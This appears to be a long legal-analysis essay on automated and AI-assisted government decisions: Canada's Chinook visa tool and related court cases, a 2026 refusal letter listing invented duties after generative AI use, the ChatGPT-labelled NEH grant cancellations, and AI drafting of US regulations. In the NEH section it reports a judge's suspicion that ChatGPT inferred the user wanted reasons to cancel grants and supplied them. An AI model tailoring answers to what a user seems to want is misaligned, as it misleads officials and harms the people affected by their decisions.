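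IRCC relies on section 186.1 of Canada's immigration statute, which permits automated systems to make decisions. CILA, a Canadian immigration lawyers' group, argues in *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence* that an automatic eligibility approval is already an interim decision. Automatic approvals may also affect the remaining applications, since an officer may be suspicious of a file that the software did not approve. IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

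The triage software and Chinook are less separate than IRCC's description suggests. In 2023 the department launched another machine-learning tool, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, to look for risk patterns in past applications. IRCC says it does not share the results directly with deciding officers. But in Mehrara's case the Federal Court found that risk indicators in Chinook could originate in patterns the tool had identified, although there were safeguards against bias in between. Mehrara's file had no risk indicator, so the court did not have to decide whether using one would have been fair.

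### Ocran and Haghshenas

IRCC tried to obtain a ruling on Chinook before any applicant did. In December 2020 an officer in Shanghai refused a study permit to Abigail Ocran, an applicant from Ghana. She did not complain about Chinook when she challenged the refusal, but IRCC asked the court to decide whether the administrative record was deficient without the deleted spreadsheets. Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, describes the case as the department's attempt to get judicial approval for the software.

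In the Federal Court's *Ocran v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022), Justice Little declined to rule on the question because the parties did not disagree about it. He upheld the refusal, although he found the officer had wrongly counted Ocran's lack of foreign travel against her. The officer had also called her study plan unreasonable and listed some facts, with "no real understanding of why they lead to that conclusion". Justice Little thought the other grounds were enough, partly because Ocran's account of her career plans was vague.

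The first important ruling was *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)*, decided by the Federal Court in 2023. Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to start a lift and escalator business in Canada, argued that artificial intelligence had produced his refusal. Justice Brown found that an officer had made the decision. He said the court had to consider whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of any use of artificial intelligence, because any other approach would "elevate process over substance".

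Justice Brown described Chinook's output as "input assembled by artificial intelligence". IRCC says this description is wrong, but still cites his ruling as confirmation that an officer's use of Chinook is irrelevant.

Haghshenas's claim that nobody had considered his application was weak. The officer had noted that he planned to pay an engineer less than the provincial average, had no evidence of clients and had budgeted for an office but no warehouse, so somebody had evidently read his business plan. However, Justice Brown's rule also applies to refusals that don't include such details.

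Haghshenas's notes also contain a sentence that reappears in Mehrara's, with the same misplaced full stop: "Weighing the factors in this application. I am not satisfied". It almost certainly came from a template. One of the two refusals discussed the business plan closely, while the court later overturned the other for ignoring the applicant's evidence, so standard wording alone is poor evidence that an officer did not read a file.

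### Evidence against the presumption

Canadian courts presume that an officer considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. This is the part of the presumption of regularity that matters most in visa cases, since an officer might not mention every document. Mehrara's lawyers asked the court to drop this presumption whenever an officer had used Chinook. They argued that officers are more likely to miss something when a tool organises and summarises applications for them.

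The lawyers filed a 1,105-page affidavit by Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who studies automation in government. They also estimated how little time the officer could have spent on the application, and pointed out that her sworn statement resembled another officer's in a similar case. The government had not produced Chinook's user manuals. The lawyers also cross-examined the officer, which the mental-process rule would normally prevent in the United States.

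Justice Battista considered this evidence speculative. The time estimate depended on untested assumptions that the government disputed, and the two statements might have resembled each other because the same government lawyers helped draft them. Neither the resemblance nor the missing manuals showed that this officer had failed to decide for herself.

He kept the presumption but said it should not be hard to rebut when an officer has failed to deal with important evidence. Mehrara had explained in detail why she needed the course, and the officer rejected that account without explaining why. Nor did the officer explain why travelling with a child, while her husband remained in Iran, made Mehrara less likely to return. The court rejected all of Mehrara's arguments about Chinook but overturned the refusal because of these gaps in the officer's reasons.

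Her lawyers had also wanted the spreadsheet and working notes, but had not formally asked the court to order their production because IRCC had already deleted them. Justice Battista said a formal request was still the proper procedure, but held that the court could see without the material that the reasons failed to answer the evidence. He regarded an officer's thoughts during the review as "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all".

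At the end of the judgment, Justice Battista warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly where an officer had seen a risk indicator. The warning did not require IRCC to change anything. It gives future applicants a better argument, but they will have to connect the deleted material to a mistake without being able to see that material.

In November 2025, the Federal Court rejected a simpler kind of evidence, matching timestamps, in *Juarez Lopez v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)*. Ana Karen Juárez Lopez, a Mexican logistics worker with two degrees, had applied to study personal fitness training. The database gave the same time for the officer's reasons and the note about Chinook. Justice Grammond held that the matching times did not show how long the officer had spent on the application, or that "the officer did not really make the decision".

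He was right about the time stamps. They probably show only when the officer saved the entries and, unlike the timeline in Carrascalao, do not show when the officer started. An applicant also sees only her own file, so she cannot tell whether the officer refused fifty others in the same hour.

*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes two refusals prepared with Chinook that Justice Grammond had overturned in 2023. In Safarian, the officer's notes were largely standard wording, and the judge found the reasoning illogical. In Khosravi, the applicant had explained a change of career in some detail, and the officer had not properly responded. Juárez's explanation was much vaguer, so a brief standard response was enough.

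### Why judges examine the reasons

This approach follows Vavilov, a 2019 Supreme Court of Canada decision under which courts usually start with an official's reasons and ask whether they justify the result. If they do, the decision is lawful whether the officer wrote every word or selected a paragraph from a menu. Officials used standard paragraphs long before Chinook. Many applications fail for the same few reasons, so an officer who has read a file carefully gains little by describing a common problem in new words.

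The approach can also help applicants. Mehrara did not have to prove what happened inside the visa office, which she probably could not have done. The government also cannot easily repair poor reasons later. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case* reports a 2026 ruling in which the court sent back a study permit refusal because the minister's lawyers could not replace the officer's reasons with their own.

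But the approach works only if written reasons are good evidence of thought. Justice Battista wrote that the presence or absence of analysis in the reasons "is sufficient to establish whether a decision maker considered" the evidence. It is fair to infer from missing analysis that the officer did not consider the evidence. The inference that an officer did consider it is weaker when the wording of the analysis comes from software, because the officer may have selected that wording after reading only the spreadsheet columns.

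Courts tend to reject standard reasons when an applicant has provided detailed evidence, because the mismatch is easy to see, and are more likely to accept them when the application is thin. The officer wrote that Juárez's plan did "not outline a clear career path", which was a fair criticism of her letter, but the same phrase would fit many other applications. A court can decide that such a refusal was reasonable without learning whether the officer read the letter. The applicant may well have deserved a refusal, but she was entitled to have an officer consider what she had sent.

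A successful challenge usually sends one application to another officer, who may use the same software. The challenge does not show how often officers accept the standard wording without reading it. Lawyers told The Logic that they were seeing more form-letter refusals that seemed unrelated to their clients' cases, but lawyers mostly meet people who think their refusal was wrong. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that court challenges are a poor way to find out about an agency's internal technology, and recommends access-to-information requests and changes to the law instead.

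Chinook's standard wording is often easy to recognize because it is too general. A language model's draft might be harder to recognize, since it could mention Mehrara's workshop, her engineering degree and the pandemic. The same problem arises when a model drafts the explanation for a new US regulation.

### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada's main rules on how departments use such tools are in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees government administration, issued it in 2019. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system the Directive covers. This questionnaire places the system on one of four levels, based on how seriously its decisions could affect matters such as people's rights, health and economic interests, and how easily the effects could be reversed.

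| Level | Likely effect of the decisions | Must a person make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | No |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | No |
| III | High, difficult to reverse and continuing | Yes |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and permanent | Yes |

The Directive also requires departments to tell people about automation and explain the resulting decisions, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

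It is debatable whether the Directive covers Chinook. The Directive originally applied to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020 and used "to recommend or make" an administrative decision. IRCC built Chinook in 2018 and has repeatedly said that the tool does not make or recommend decisions. The Treasury Board later extended the Directive to assessments related to a decision. The Directive's definition of an automated decision system includes technology that assists a person's judgement, so calling a tool an assistant does not by itself exempt it.

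IRCC's best argument is that Chinook only displays information and does not assess anything. That is convincing for the columns in Module 3 but less so for Module 4, which supplies reasons for a refusal. The department's own practice also suggests wider coverage. IRCC said in its 2026 briefing that it carries out impact assessments for all automated systems that support officers' decisions, "whether these systems use AI or not". It had agreed to prepare one for Chinook after recommendations from a parliamentary committee, but its February 2024 note still gave autumn 2023 as the expected completion date.

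Even at Level IV, requiring a human to make the final decision would change little about Chinook, because an officer already makes it. An officer who accepts the standard wording without opening the documents would appear to comply. The duties to assess the tool and explain its role would probably help applicants more, since applicants could learn what an officer normally sees and which wording the software supplies.

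### Invented facts in 2026

A refusal in February 2026 raised more serious doubts about an officer's review than any of the Chinook cases. Kémy Adé, a French immunologist working at McMaster University, had applied for permanent residence. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) relays a Toronto Star report that IRCC refused her because her duties did not match the work experience she claimed. The refusal letter listed duties such as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had never performed or mentioned in her application.

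The letter disclosed that IRCC had used generative artificial intelligence and stated that an officer had verified everything it generated. This was believed to be the first such disclosure in a Canadian immigration refusal. Adé's lawyer asked how anyone could have read that description and thought it matched his client. IRCC reopened the file at his request.

How the mistake happened is unclear from the published accounts. The software may have invented the duties, or someone may have mixed up two files. Either way, an officer who compared the description with Adé's application should have noticed the error, so it is hard to believe the statement that an officer had verified the text. A court could have overturned this refusal on the reasons alone. But a summary that left out a favourable document would be harder to detect, because the letter would contain nothing false for the applicant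 to notice.

IRCC's 2026 briefing, dated the same month, is hard to reconcile with the letter. In it, the department said it does not allow generative tools to support decisions on applications, but also said it uses generative AI to create summaries. IRCC may not count a summary as decision support, but an officer who relies on one instead of the file may decide on facts that the software got wrong.

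Invented material in a decision is not always evidence that the official used artificial intelligence. On 3 November 2026 the Federal Court overturned a decision by Canada's refugee board to take away the refugee status of a man named Horvath. In deciding whether criminal harassment was a serious crime, the board had quoted a Federal Court ruling that did not exist. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that nobody in court raised the use of AI. Horvath's lawyer thought the board member had carelessly misread the many cases the government had supplied, and the board says it tells its members not to use AI in writing decisions.

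Justice Grant found it "completely unclear" how the quotation had come about. He did not need to know, because the board had relied on the quotation to answer the central question. The board would have to find out how the error happened to work out whether other decisions contain the same kind of mistake.

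## The US humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

In April 2025, recipients of more than 1,400 US humanities grants, worth over $100 million, received letters cancelling them. The letters carried the name of the acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency. The recipients eventually obtained the question an official had put to ChatGPT, its answers, the spreadsheets into which he copied them, and sworn testimony from the people involved. Canadian visa applicants, by contrast, never saw the notes that officers typed into Chinook, because the immigration department deleted them every day. A year after the letters were sent, a federal judge in New York ruled that the acting chair had not made the decision to cancel the grants.

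Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, dated 7 May 2026, decided two lawsuits together. The American Council of Learned Societies and two other scholarly associations brought one, and the Authors Guild and seven individual grant holders brought the other. The plaintiffs won on grounds of lack of authority, free speech and equal protection.

### The chair's power over grants

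Congress created the NEH in 1965 and gave the power to make grants to its chair, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. The National Council on the Humanities, made up of the chair and 26 private citizens, advises the chair. Outside experts and NEH staff review applications before the Council does. The chair must then wait for the Council's recommendation before approving or rejecting an application, except for some small grants or when the Council takes unreasonably long. Adam Wolfson, who has twice been acting chair, testified that chairs followed the Council's recommendations more than 90% of the time.

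The statute covers taking back a grant in much less detail. If a recipient substantially fails to carry out a project's purposes, the chair may count that against future applications, stop the recipient from using the NEH's name, or require a disclaimer. A general federal regulation also lets an agency end an award that no longer serves its priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law". Wolfson could recall only a couple of cancellations in about two decades at the NEH, and in the ones he described, the recipient had broken the grant's terms. In an earlier ruling, *NEH Order 7 25 2025* (2025), Judge McMahon noted that under the award terms only the NEH's own grants office could issue or revise an award.

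### From staff ratings to ChatGPT

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, federal funding for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice and what he called gender ideology. NEH staff rated the connection of each grant awarded since January 2021 with these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. They did not cancel any grants. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, testified that the aim was to identify grants for possible cancellation.

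On 12 March, McDonald and Wolfson met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up in his executive office to cut spending. Both men were in their twenties and had no experience of government or managing grants before DOGE. Fox had already searched the NEH's grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The same day, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from President Biden's term, with about $322 million still unpaid.

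Fox then turned to the grants that NEH staff had marked not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, followed by an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

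One description was for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste rules. ChatGPT answered yes, saying that the industry had influenced municipal officials, and added "#DEI". Another was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in the years after the Civil War. ChatGPT classed it as DEI because it "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights".

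The wording of the question probably accounts for many of these answers, since "at all" covers even a slight connection. Judge McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. That is plausible, although ChatGPT did answer no for some descriptions. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation by running the same descriptions with a more neutral question.

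Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings. The final lists named about 1,477 grants to cancel and only about 40 to keep, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 carried a DEI label. Judge McMahon found that DOGE cancelled the other 400 or so because the Biden administration had awarded them, so ChatGPT's answers can't explain those cancellations.

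### What the acting chair did

The lists McDonald received had a column headed "DEI Rationale", and nobody told him that ChatGPT had written entries in it. He testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him some of the entries, he agreed that several did not identify any connection with DEI.

On 31 March, Fox wrote to McDonald, "We're getting pressure from the top on this", and said DOGE would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to hurry McDonald. On 1 April, McDonald emailed Fox asking him to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, and added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision".

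| Step | Who took it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the grants | NEH staff | Their spreadsheet |
| Questioned ChatGPT and copied its answers | Fox | His testimony and spreadsheets |
| Prepared the final lists | Fox | McDonald's testimony |
| Asked for some grants to continue | McDonald | His email of 1 April |
| Rejected that request | Fox and Cavanaugh | Cavanaugh's testimony |
| Sent the letters | Fox | His testimony |
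| Typed McDonald's signature | Probably someone at DOGE | McDonald's testimony that he had not |

McDonald let DOGE use his name on the letters, which Fox sent from an email address outside the NEH. One version said that the agency was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda and that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although nobody had checked whether any recipient had broken them. It did not mention DEI, ChatGPT or DOGE, so a recipient could not have learned from it who had chosen the grant for cancellation or how.

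NEH staff told some recipients that the agency had not made the decision. Its chief information officer wrote to one, "DOGE did indeed cancel your award", and its director of research programmes wrote that "this was not an agency decision". Few challengers have such evidence. In the visa and detention cases, no insider wrote to tell the people affected that somebody else had decided.

### From 27 documents to 3,700

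The recipients sued in May 2025. In July, Judge McMahon found that the cancellations probably violated free speech and barred the NEH from committing the money elsewhere while the case continued. She did not order it to pay the grants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. She also held that the challengers had not shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. The rest of the case depended on her refusal to dismiss that claim, which the American Historical Association's *Plaintiffs Have Filed An Appeal to Judge's Decision Dismissing Core Claims* (2025) reported.

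| Date | Evidence on who had decided | Ruling on the authority claim |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | None from discovery | Success not shown to be likely, but the claim continues |
| December 2025 | 27 documents, all produced by the NEH | None yet, because the file is incomplete |
| May 2026 | About 3,700 more documents, and depositions | The challengers win without a trial |

The government had offered the 27 documents as the administrative record, which courts normally presume to be complete. But it had cancelled more than 1,400 grants in three days, and the documents plainly did not explain how anyone had selected those grants, who had applied the criteria, or what those people had read. Judge McMahon ordered the government to complete the record and allowed discovery.

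The new material included Fox's keyword lists and his exchanges with ChatGPT. Judge McMahon wrote that the government had misrepresented the first file as complete and had not searched for documents in good faith. She cited the Supreme Court's census ruling, in which the justices rejected a contrived reason.

It is unclear when the government produced McDonald's email of 1 April, which became the most important document in the case. Its reference number belongs to the series for the NEH's administrative record, which suggests that the government produced it early. But according to Judge McMahon, the first 27 documents contained nothing about DOGE's role.

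The scale of the cancellations made the missing material easier to notice. Someone who had lost one grant and couldn't compare it with others might have received a file containing the project description, a staff rating and the letter. That file would have looked like a thin but adequate record of an ordinary decision, and a judge would have had little reason to order more.

Lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath. Many of their questions were about who had done what, which the mental-process rule does not protect, but they also asked Fox why he considered particular projects DEI. Judge McMahon did not discuss the rule. In March 2026 she let the scholarly groups post videos of the DOGE depositions online because they centred on "public officials acting in their official capacities", according to Law360's *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et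 al*. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the groups asked for judgment without a trial that month, relying on the depositions and records.

McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages were permanently lost. The scholarly associations asked Judge McMahon to penalise the government for the loss. She thought the messages might well have supported the associations' case, but refused because they had won without them and had not proved that anyone deleted messages to keep them out of court.

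The refusal did no harm here, but it would matter in a case with fewer surviving emails. Under the federal rule, a judge may presume that lost messages were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Gross carelessness isn't enough. Australian judges drew inferences against Peter Dutton merely because his office did not call an obvious witness.

### Whether McDonald was "the final decider"

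The government answered the authority claim by saying that McDonald had made the decision. McDonald testified in his deposition that he "was the final decider". A judge who rules without a trial normally may not choose between conflicting accounts, but Judge McMahon set McDonald's claim aside because his own email and the rest of his testimony contradicted it. He could not explain, for instance, why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones.

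An appeal court might be less willing to do so. McDonald allowed DOGE to send the letters in his name, and the government could argue that he had chosen to go along with its judgement. The emails make that argument hard to believe. Fox had told him that "we will carry these plans out" and asked him to say if he was "no longer interested", treating his agreement as optional. When McDonald tried to save some grants, the two men overruled him.

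Judge McMahon's finding that DOGE made the decision left the government with little to argue, because no statute gave DOGE any power over NEH grants. Trump's executive orders told agency heads to review and cancel grants in consultation with DOGE staff, whose role was to advise. In a case about public access to DOGE's records, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". McMahon called McDonald's name on the letters "a fig leaf" and concluded that the cancellations were ultra vires, or beyond legal authority.

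Even the English Carltona principle, which treats an official's decision as the minister's own, would have been little help to the government. It assumes the minister can instruct the official, but Fox and Cavanaugh did not work for McDonald and refused to do as he asked.

The legal basis of the ruling is less secure than the facts. Judge McMahon used a narrow form of review that courts allow only when no statute rules it out, the challenger has no other adequate remedy, and an agency has plainly exceeded its powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court said that the agency must also have breached a specific prohibition in the statute. Under the NEH's statute the chair awards grants, but Judge McMahon acknowledged that those provisions do not cover cancelling them. She reasoned that a body with no power at all is in a worse position than one that has misread its powers. Her reasoning is persuasive,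 but a court that insisted on an express prohibition would struggle to find one.

### Free speech and equal protection

The two constitutional rulings do not depend on who made the decision. On free speech, the government argued that it does not have to fund every kind of expression. The Supreme Court has accepted this in several cases, including one about limits on federally funded family planning. Judge McMahon answered that Congress had set those limits itself, whereas it had told the NEH to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American culture. NEH grants also fund what scholars and writers want to say rather than the government's own message.

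An administration may therefore set lawful priorities for new grants, but it may not cancel existing ones because it dislikes the views it sees in them or the administration that awarded them. Under this reasoning, the accuracy of ChatGPT's labels hardly mattered. The plastics history had no evident connection with DEI, but DOGE cancelled the grant because it believed there was one, and the government's motive made the cancellation unlawful.

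On equal protection, the judge relied on Fox's search terms and ChatGPT's explanations. Hundreds of those explanations rested solely on the race, sex or other protected trait of the people a project was about. ChatGPT had answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans but no for a reading programme involving veterans in West Texas, because the programme "focuses on veterans". When asked why the Colfax documentary was DEI, Fox replied, "It's focused on a singular race."

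The government denied classifying anyone by a protected trait and said it was rewarding merit and cutting waste. Judge McMahon found no evidence that anybody had compared the projects' merit. She did not fully answer a better objection, that DOGE sorted projects by subject rather than recipients by race. A white historian of the Colfax Massacre would have lost the grant too. Equal protection usually concerns how the government treats people, so the free speech ruling fits these facts more closely.

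### Whose classifications they were

The government's lawyers also argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out context, and Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". Judge McMahon read this as an attempt to blame ChatGPT. She pointed out that lawyers caught filing briefs with citations invented by AI could have made the same excuse, but that most had accepted their punishment.

She rejected it because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and set the criterion, and because Fox had then copied the answers word for word into the spreadsheets from which he built the final list. She also noted that the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

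Australia's deeming provisions have a similar effect by statute, but Judge McMahon relied on what people had done with the output. In the Australian case on Joseph Pintarich's tax debt, the tax office was not bound by the wording of a computer-generated letter because its officer had never reached the conclusion written in it. The lack of human thought gave the US government no such defence, and Fox's failure to check ChatGPT's answers made it easier to treat them as his own.

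The rule covers constitutional claims, and in this case people had clearly adopted the output. The rule does not settle what happens when a system issues decisions that no official sees, although choosing the tool and the question, as DOGE did here, would still be a reason to hold an agency responsible.

Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, writes that DOGE "rubber-stamped ChatGPT's outputs" and warns agencies not to treat language models as decision-makers. "Rubber-stamped" fairly describes how Fox handled the labels, but it overstates ChatGPT's effect on the outcome. Fox and Cavanaugh had singled out grants from the Biden years before they got any answers from ChatGPT, and they cancelled hundreds of grants without a DEI label. Fox also defended several of ChatGPT's labels when lawyers questioned him.

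Judge McMahon found that Fox and Cavanaugh had decided to cancel the grants without the authority to do so. She did not find that ChatGPT had made the decision, and her ruling on authority would have been the same if the two men had read every application and never used it. Fox's decision did not count as the NEH's because the statute gave the agency's powers over grants to one office. His labels still counted as the government's own, since the Constitution limits anyone who acts for the government.

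Judge McMahon also did not rule on the complaint closest to rubber-stamping, because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on her power to hear it. The challengers had argued under the Administrative Procedure Act that the cancellations were arbitrary because nobody had considered the grants individually. Since she left that claim undecided, she did not have to say how carefully an official must check an AI system's output before relying on it.

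### If McDonald had approved the list

The authority claim succeeded because DOGE had overridden the chair. If McDonald had read Fox's list on 1 April, replied that he approved it, and signed the letters himself, the claim in that form would probably have failed. Taking DOGE's advice would not have been unlawful in itself, and in Morgan I the Supreme Court had allowed subordinates to sift the material for the official who decides.

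The challengers could have replied that his approval was a formality. He did not know where the labels came from and could not explain the choices. Judge McMahon wrote that someone who cannot say why some grants survived does not exercise "meaningful decisionmaking authority", so she might have questioned whether he had actually decided, even with a genuine signature.

But she would have had less evidence. With the right official's approval in the file, the presumption of regularity would have favoured the government. Under the mental-process rule, the challengers might have had to make a strong showing of bad faith before they could ask McDonald how he had used the list. The Supreme Court presumed in 1926 that Frank Polk knew the material facts when he authorised the sale of the German patents, and a court could have presumed the same of McDonald.

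They could also have argued that not even the chair may cancel grants in bulk for these reasons. Parts of the opinion support this, including a remark that the statute does not authorise "wholesale revocation" on the ground that a new administration disagrees with the last one. But they would then have been complaining that the right official had misused his power, and the Supreme Court has warned against presenting ordinary disputes over statutory power as ultra vires claims. Plaintiffs usually bring such complaints under the Administrative Procedure Act, on which Judge McMahon declined to rule.

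McDonald's approval would not have made these cancellations lawful, because the free speech and equal protection claims would still have succeeded. The recipients would have had a harder case if the criterion had been lawful. If Fox had asked ChatGPT which projects were least likely to finish on time, and McDonald had approved the list without reading it, the authority and constitutional rulings would have helped them little. They would have had to prove that McDonald never considered their grants.

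### The contract argument and the appeals

The government's best argument on appeal is probably that the recipients sued in the wrong court. The Tucker Act sends most contract claims against the United States for more than $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. The government said that a grant is a contract and that the recipients were really seeking payment.

The government relied on two emergency orders from 2025, in which the Supreme Court had sided with it, at least in part, over cancelled education and medical research grants. Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote in the second. She thought the trial court probably could not hear a challenge to the cancellations themselves but probably could hear one to the policy behind them.

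Judge McMahon distinguished both orders because they concerned claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear the constitutional claims in this case or declare the cancellations void, so sending the recipients there would have left no court to hear those claims. She also avoided ordering any payment. Her injunction requires the government to withdraw the letters and forbids it to redirect the money because of the cancellations, but the NEH may still act against a grant for lawful reasons specific to that grant. Recipients may therefore have to bring a second lawsuit to collect what they are owed.

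Guillén (2026) reports in *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* that in August 2026 another federal appeals court ruled against a freeze on thousands of environmental and infrastructure grants, but said it could not force agencies to pay them out. Judge McMahon drew a similar line between declaring a cancellation unlawful and ordering payment.

One of two appeals in the NEH litigation does not concern the cancelled grants. The scholarly associations filed it in August 2025, after Judge McMahon dismissed their claims about the closing of NEH offices and programmes. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* (2026) gave 29 May 2026 as the date for argument.

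The other appeal is before the federal appeals court in New York, which is considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The government lost on that question in May 2026, so this is presumably its appeal, and it appeared to be undecided in late 2026. If the judges accept the contract argument, they could overturn the whole judgment, including the rule on AI classifications, without disputing any finding about what Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald did.

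## US regulations drafted with AI

A federal regulation is legally binding and usually affects more people than the cancellation of a single humanities grant, and the agency has to publish its reasons for it. Staff used to take months to write those reasons, but in 2025 DOGE and the Transportation Department both began promoting tools that can write them in minutes. As of late 2026, no agency appears to have acknowledged using such a tool to draft a particular published rule.

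### From proposal to final rule

For most rules, the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish a proposal and accept comments from anyone. The agency may issue the final rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented", and must include a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Repealing a rule takes the same steps as making one, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026).

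Agencies put the explanation in a preamble, which is now rarely concise. Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, trace the growth of preambles to the courts' practice of judging agencies by the reasons they gave at the time. An agency that leaves a serious objection unanswered may lose in court, so it answers as many objections as it can. Under *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision, an agency also acts unlawfully if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts its own evidence.

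Officials have to judge whether to regulate at all and which of the possible rules to propose. After the comment period, they decide which objections matter and whether any should change the proposal. Then someone with authority adopts a final version and the reasons for it. Staff have always drafted most of the text, and the statute does not prohibit this. But a law that requires a department to set "appropriate" safety standards may allow several different standards, and the department has to choose among them.

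### Gemini at the Transportation Department

In December 2025, more than 100 Transportation Department employees attended a demonstration of how Google's Gemini model could write regulations. ProPublica, which reviewed meeting notes and interviewed six staff members, reported that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the work. One employee took this to mean staff would become proofreaders. Another remembered the presenter calling most of the text in preambles "word salad". Gemini's sample proposal looked convincing but appeared to lack the text of the regulation itself.

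The following month Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that getting a draft from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, ready for the White House office that reviews important regulations. "We want good enough," he said. The department had lost more than 100 lawyers since President Trump's return, which is probably part of why drafting with AI appealed to it. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the administration as a whole is cutting staff while trying to rescind a great many rules.

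If a draft takes 20 minutes, officials could still have weeks of the 30 days to argue over the text and rewrite it. The remark about word salad is more worrying, because an agency has to show in the preamble that it considered the objections, and people who regard the preamble as filler are unlikely to check it closely.

One staff member who had attended a briefing on the subject told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule. ProPublica did not identify the rule. The department did not respond to questions, and the White House did not say whether other agencies had similar plans. Four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no such plans.

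### Deletion as the default

DOGE had gone further in the summer of 2025, when it presented a tool called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The tool is named after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate and third-year undergraduate, and runs mainly on Gemini. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) contains the instructions and slides, which HUD later released to Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that often sues the administration.

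SweetREX produced a spreadsheet with one row for each section of HUD's regulations. The tool marked whether a statute required the section and recommended keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. DOGE told the reviewers, "We start with the position that the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case." A reviewer who agreed with a deletion only had to select "AGREE". To keep a section the tool had marked for deletion, the reviewer was supposed to write three or four sentences explaining why it was essential. To delete a section the tool would have kept, the reviewer had to write only about one sentence.

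As James Goodwin and Arvind Salem note in *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment, staff had to justify any disagreement in writing. Agreeing took one word, while disagreeing took four sentences. That is little work for one section, but Goodwin and Salem report that DOGE used the tool to review more than a thousand sections at HUD. Staff who wanted to save 300 of them would have had to write about a thousand sentences. A column full of "AGREE" could therefore reflect careful agreement or a shortage of time.

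SweetREX's nine criteria called for policy judgements as well as checks of what statutes require. One was whether a rule's costs "appear to outweigh public benefits", and another was whether the rule got in the way of innovation. An administration may decide that it wants fewer regulations and make its staff argue for each one, but here the software gave the first answer to these policy questions.

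Staff would write even less in the later stages. SweetREX would draft the proposal and a version for the faster procedure that agencies use for uncontroversial changes. After the comment period, it would group the comments into arguments, staff would select the ones they wanted in the final rule, and a draft would arrive by email within a few minutes. DOGE estimated that lawyers would need 1.2 hours for each regulatory section instead of 30. That included 12 minutes to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments, or less than a hundredth of a second for each. In *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that this work often took weeks even on hurried rules.

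DOGE insisted that people would remain in charge. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* notes how often the slides refer to policy staff and lawyers making the decisions. A HUD spokesperson said in 2025, as The Daily Beast reported, that the aim was not to replace the "judgement, discretion and expertise of staff". DOGE also told HUD that the tool's "evidence-backed flags protect you in court".

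### Plans and confirmed uses

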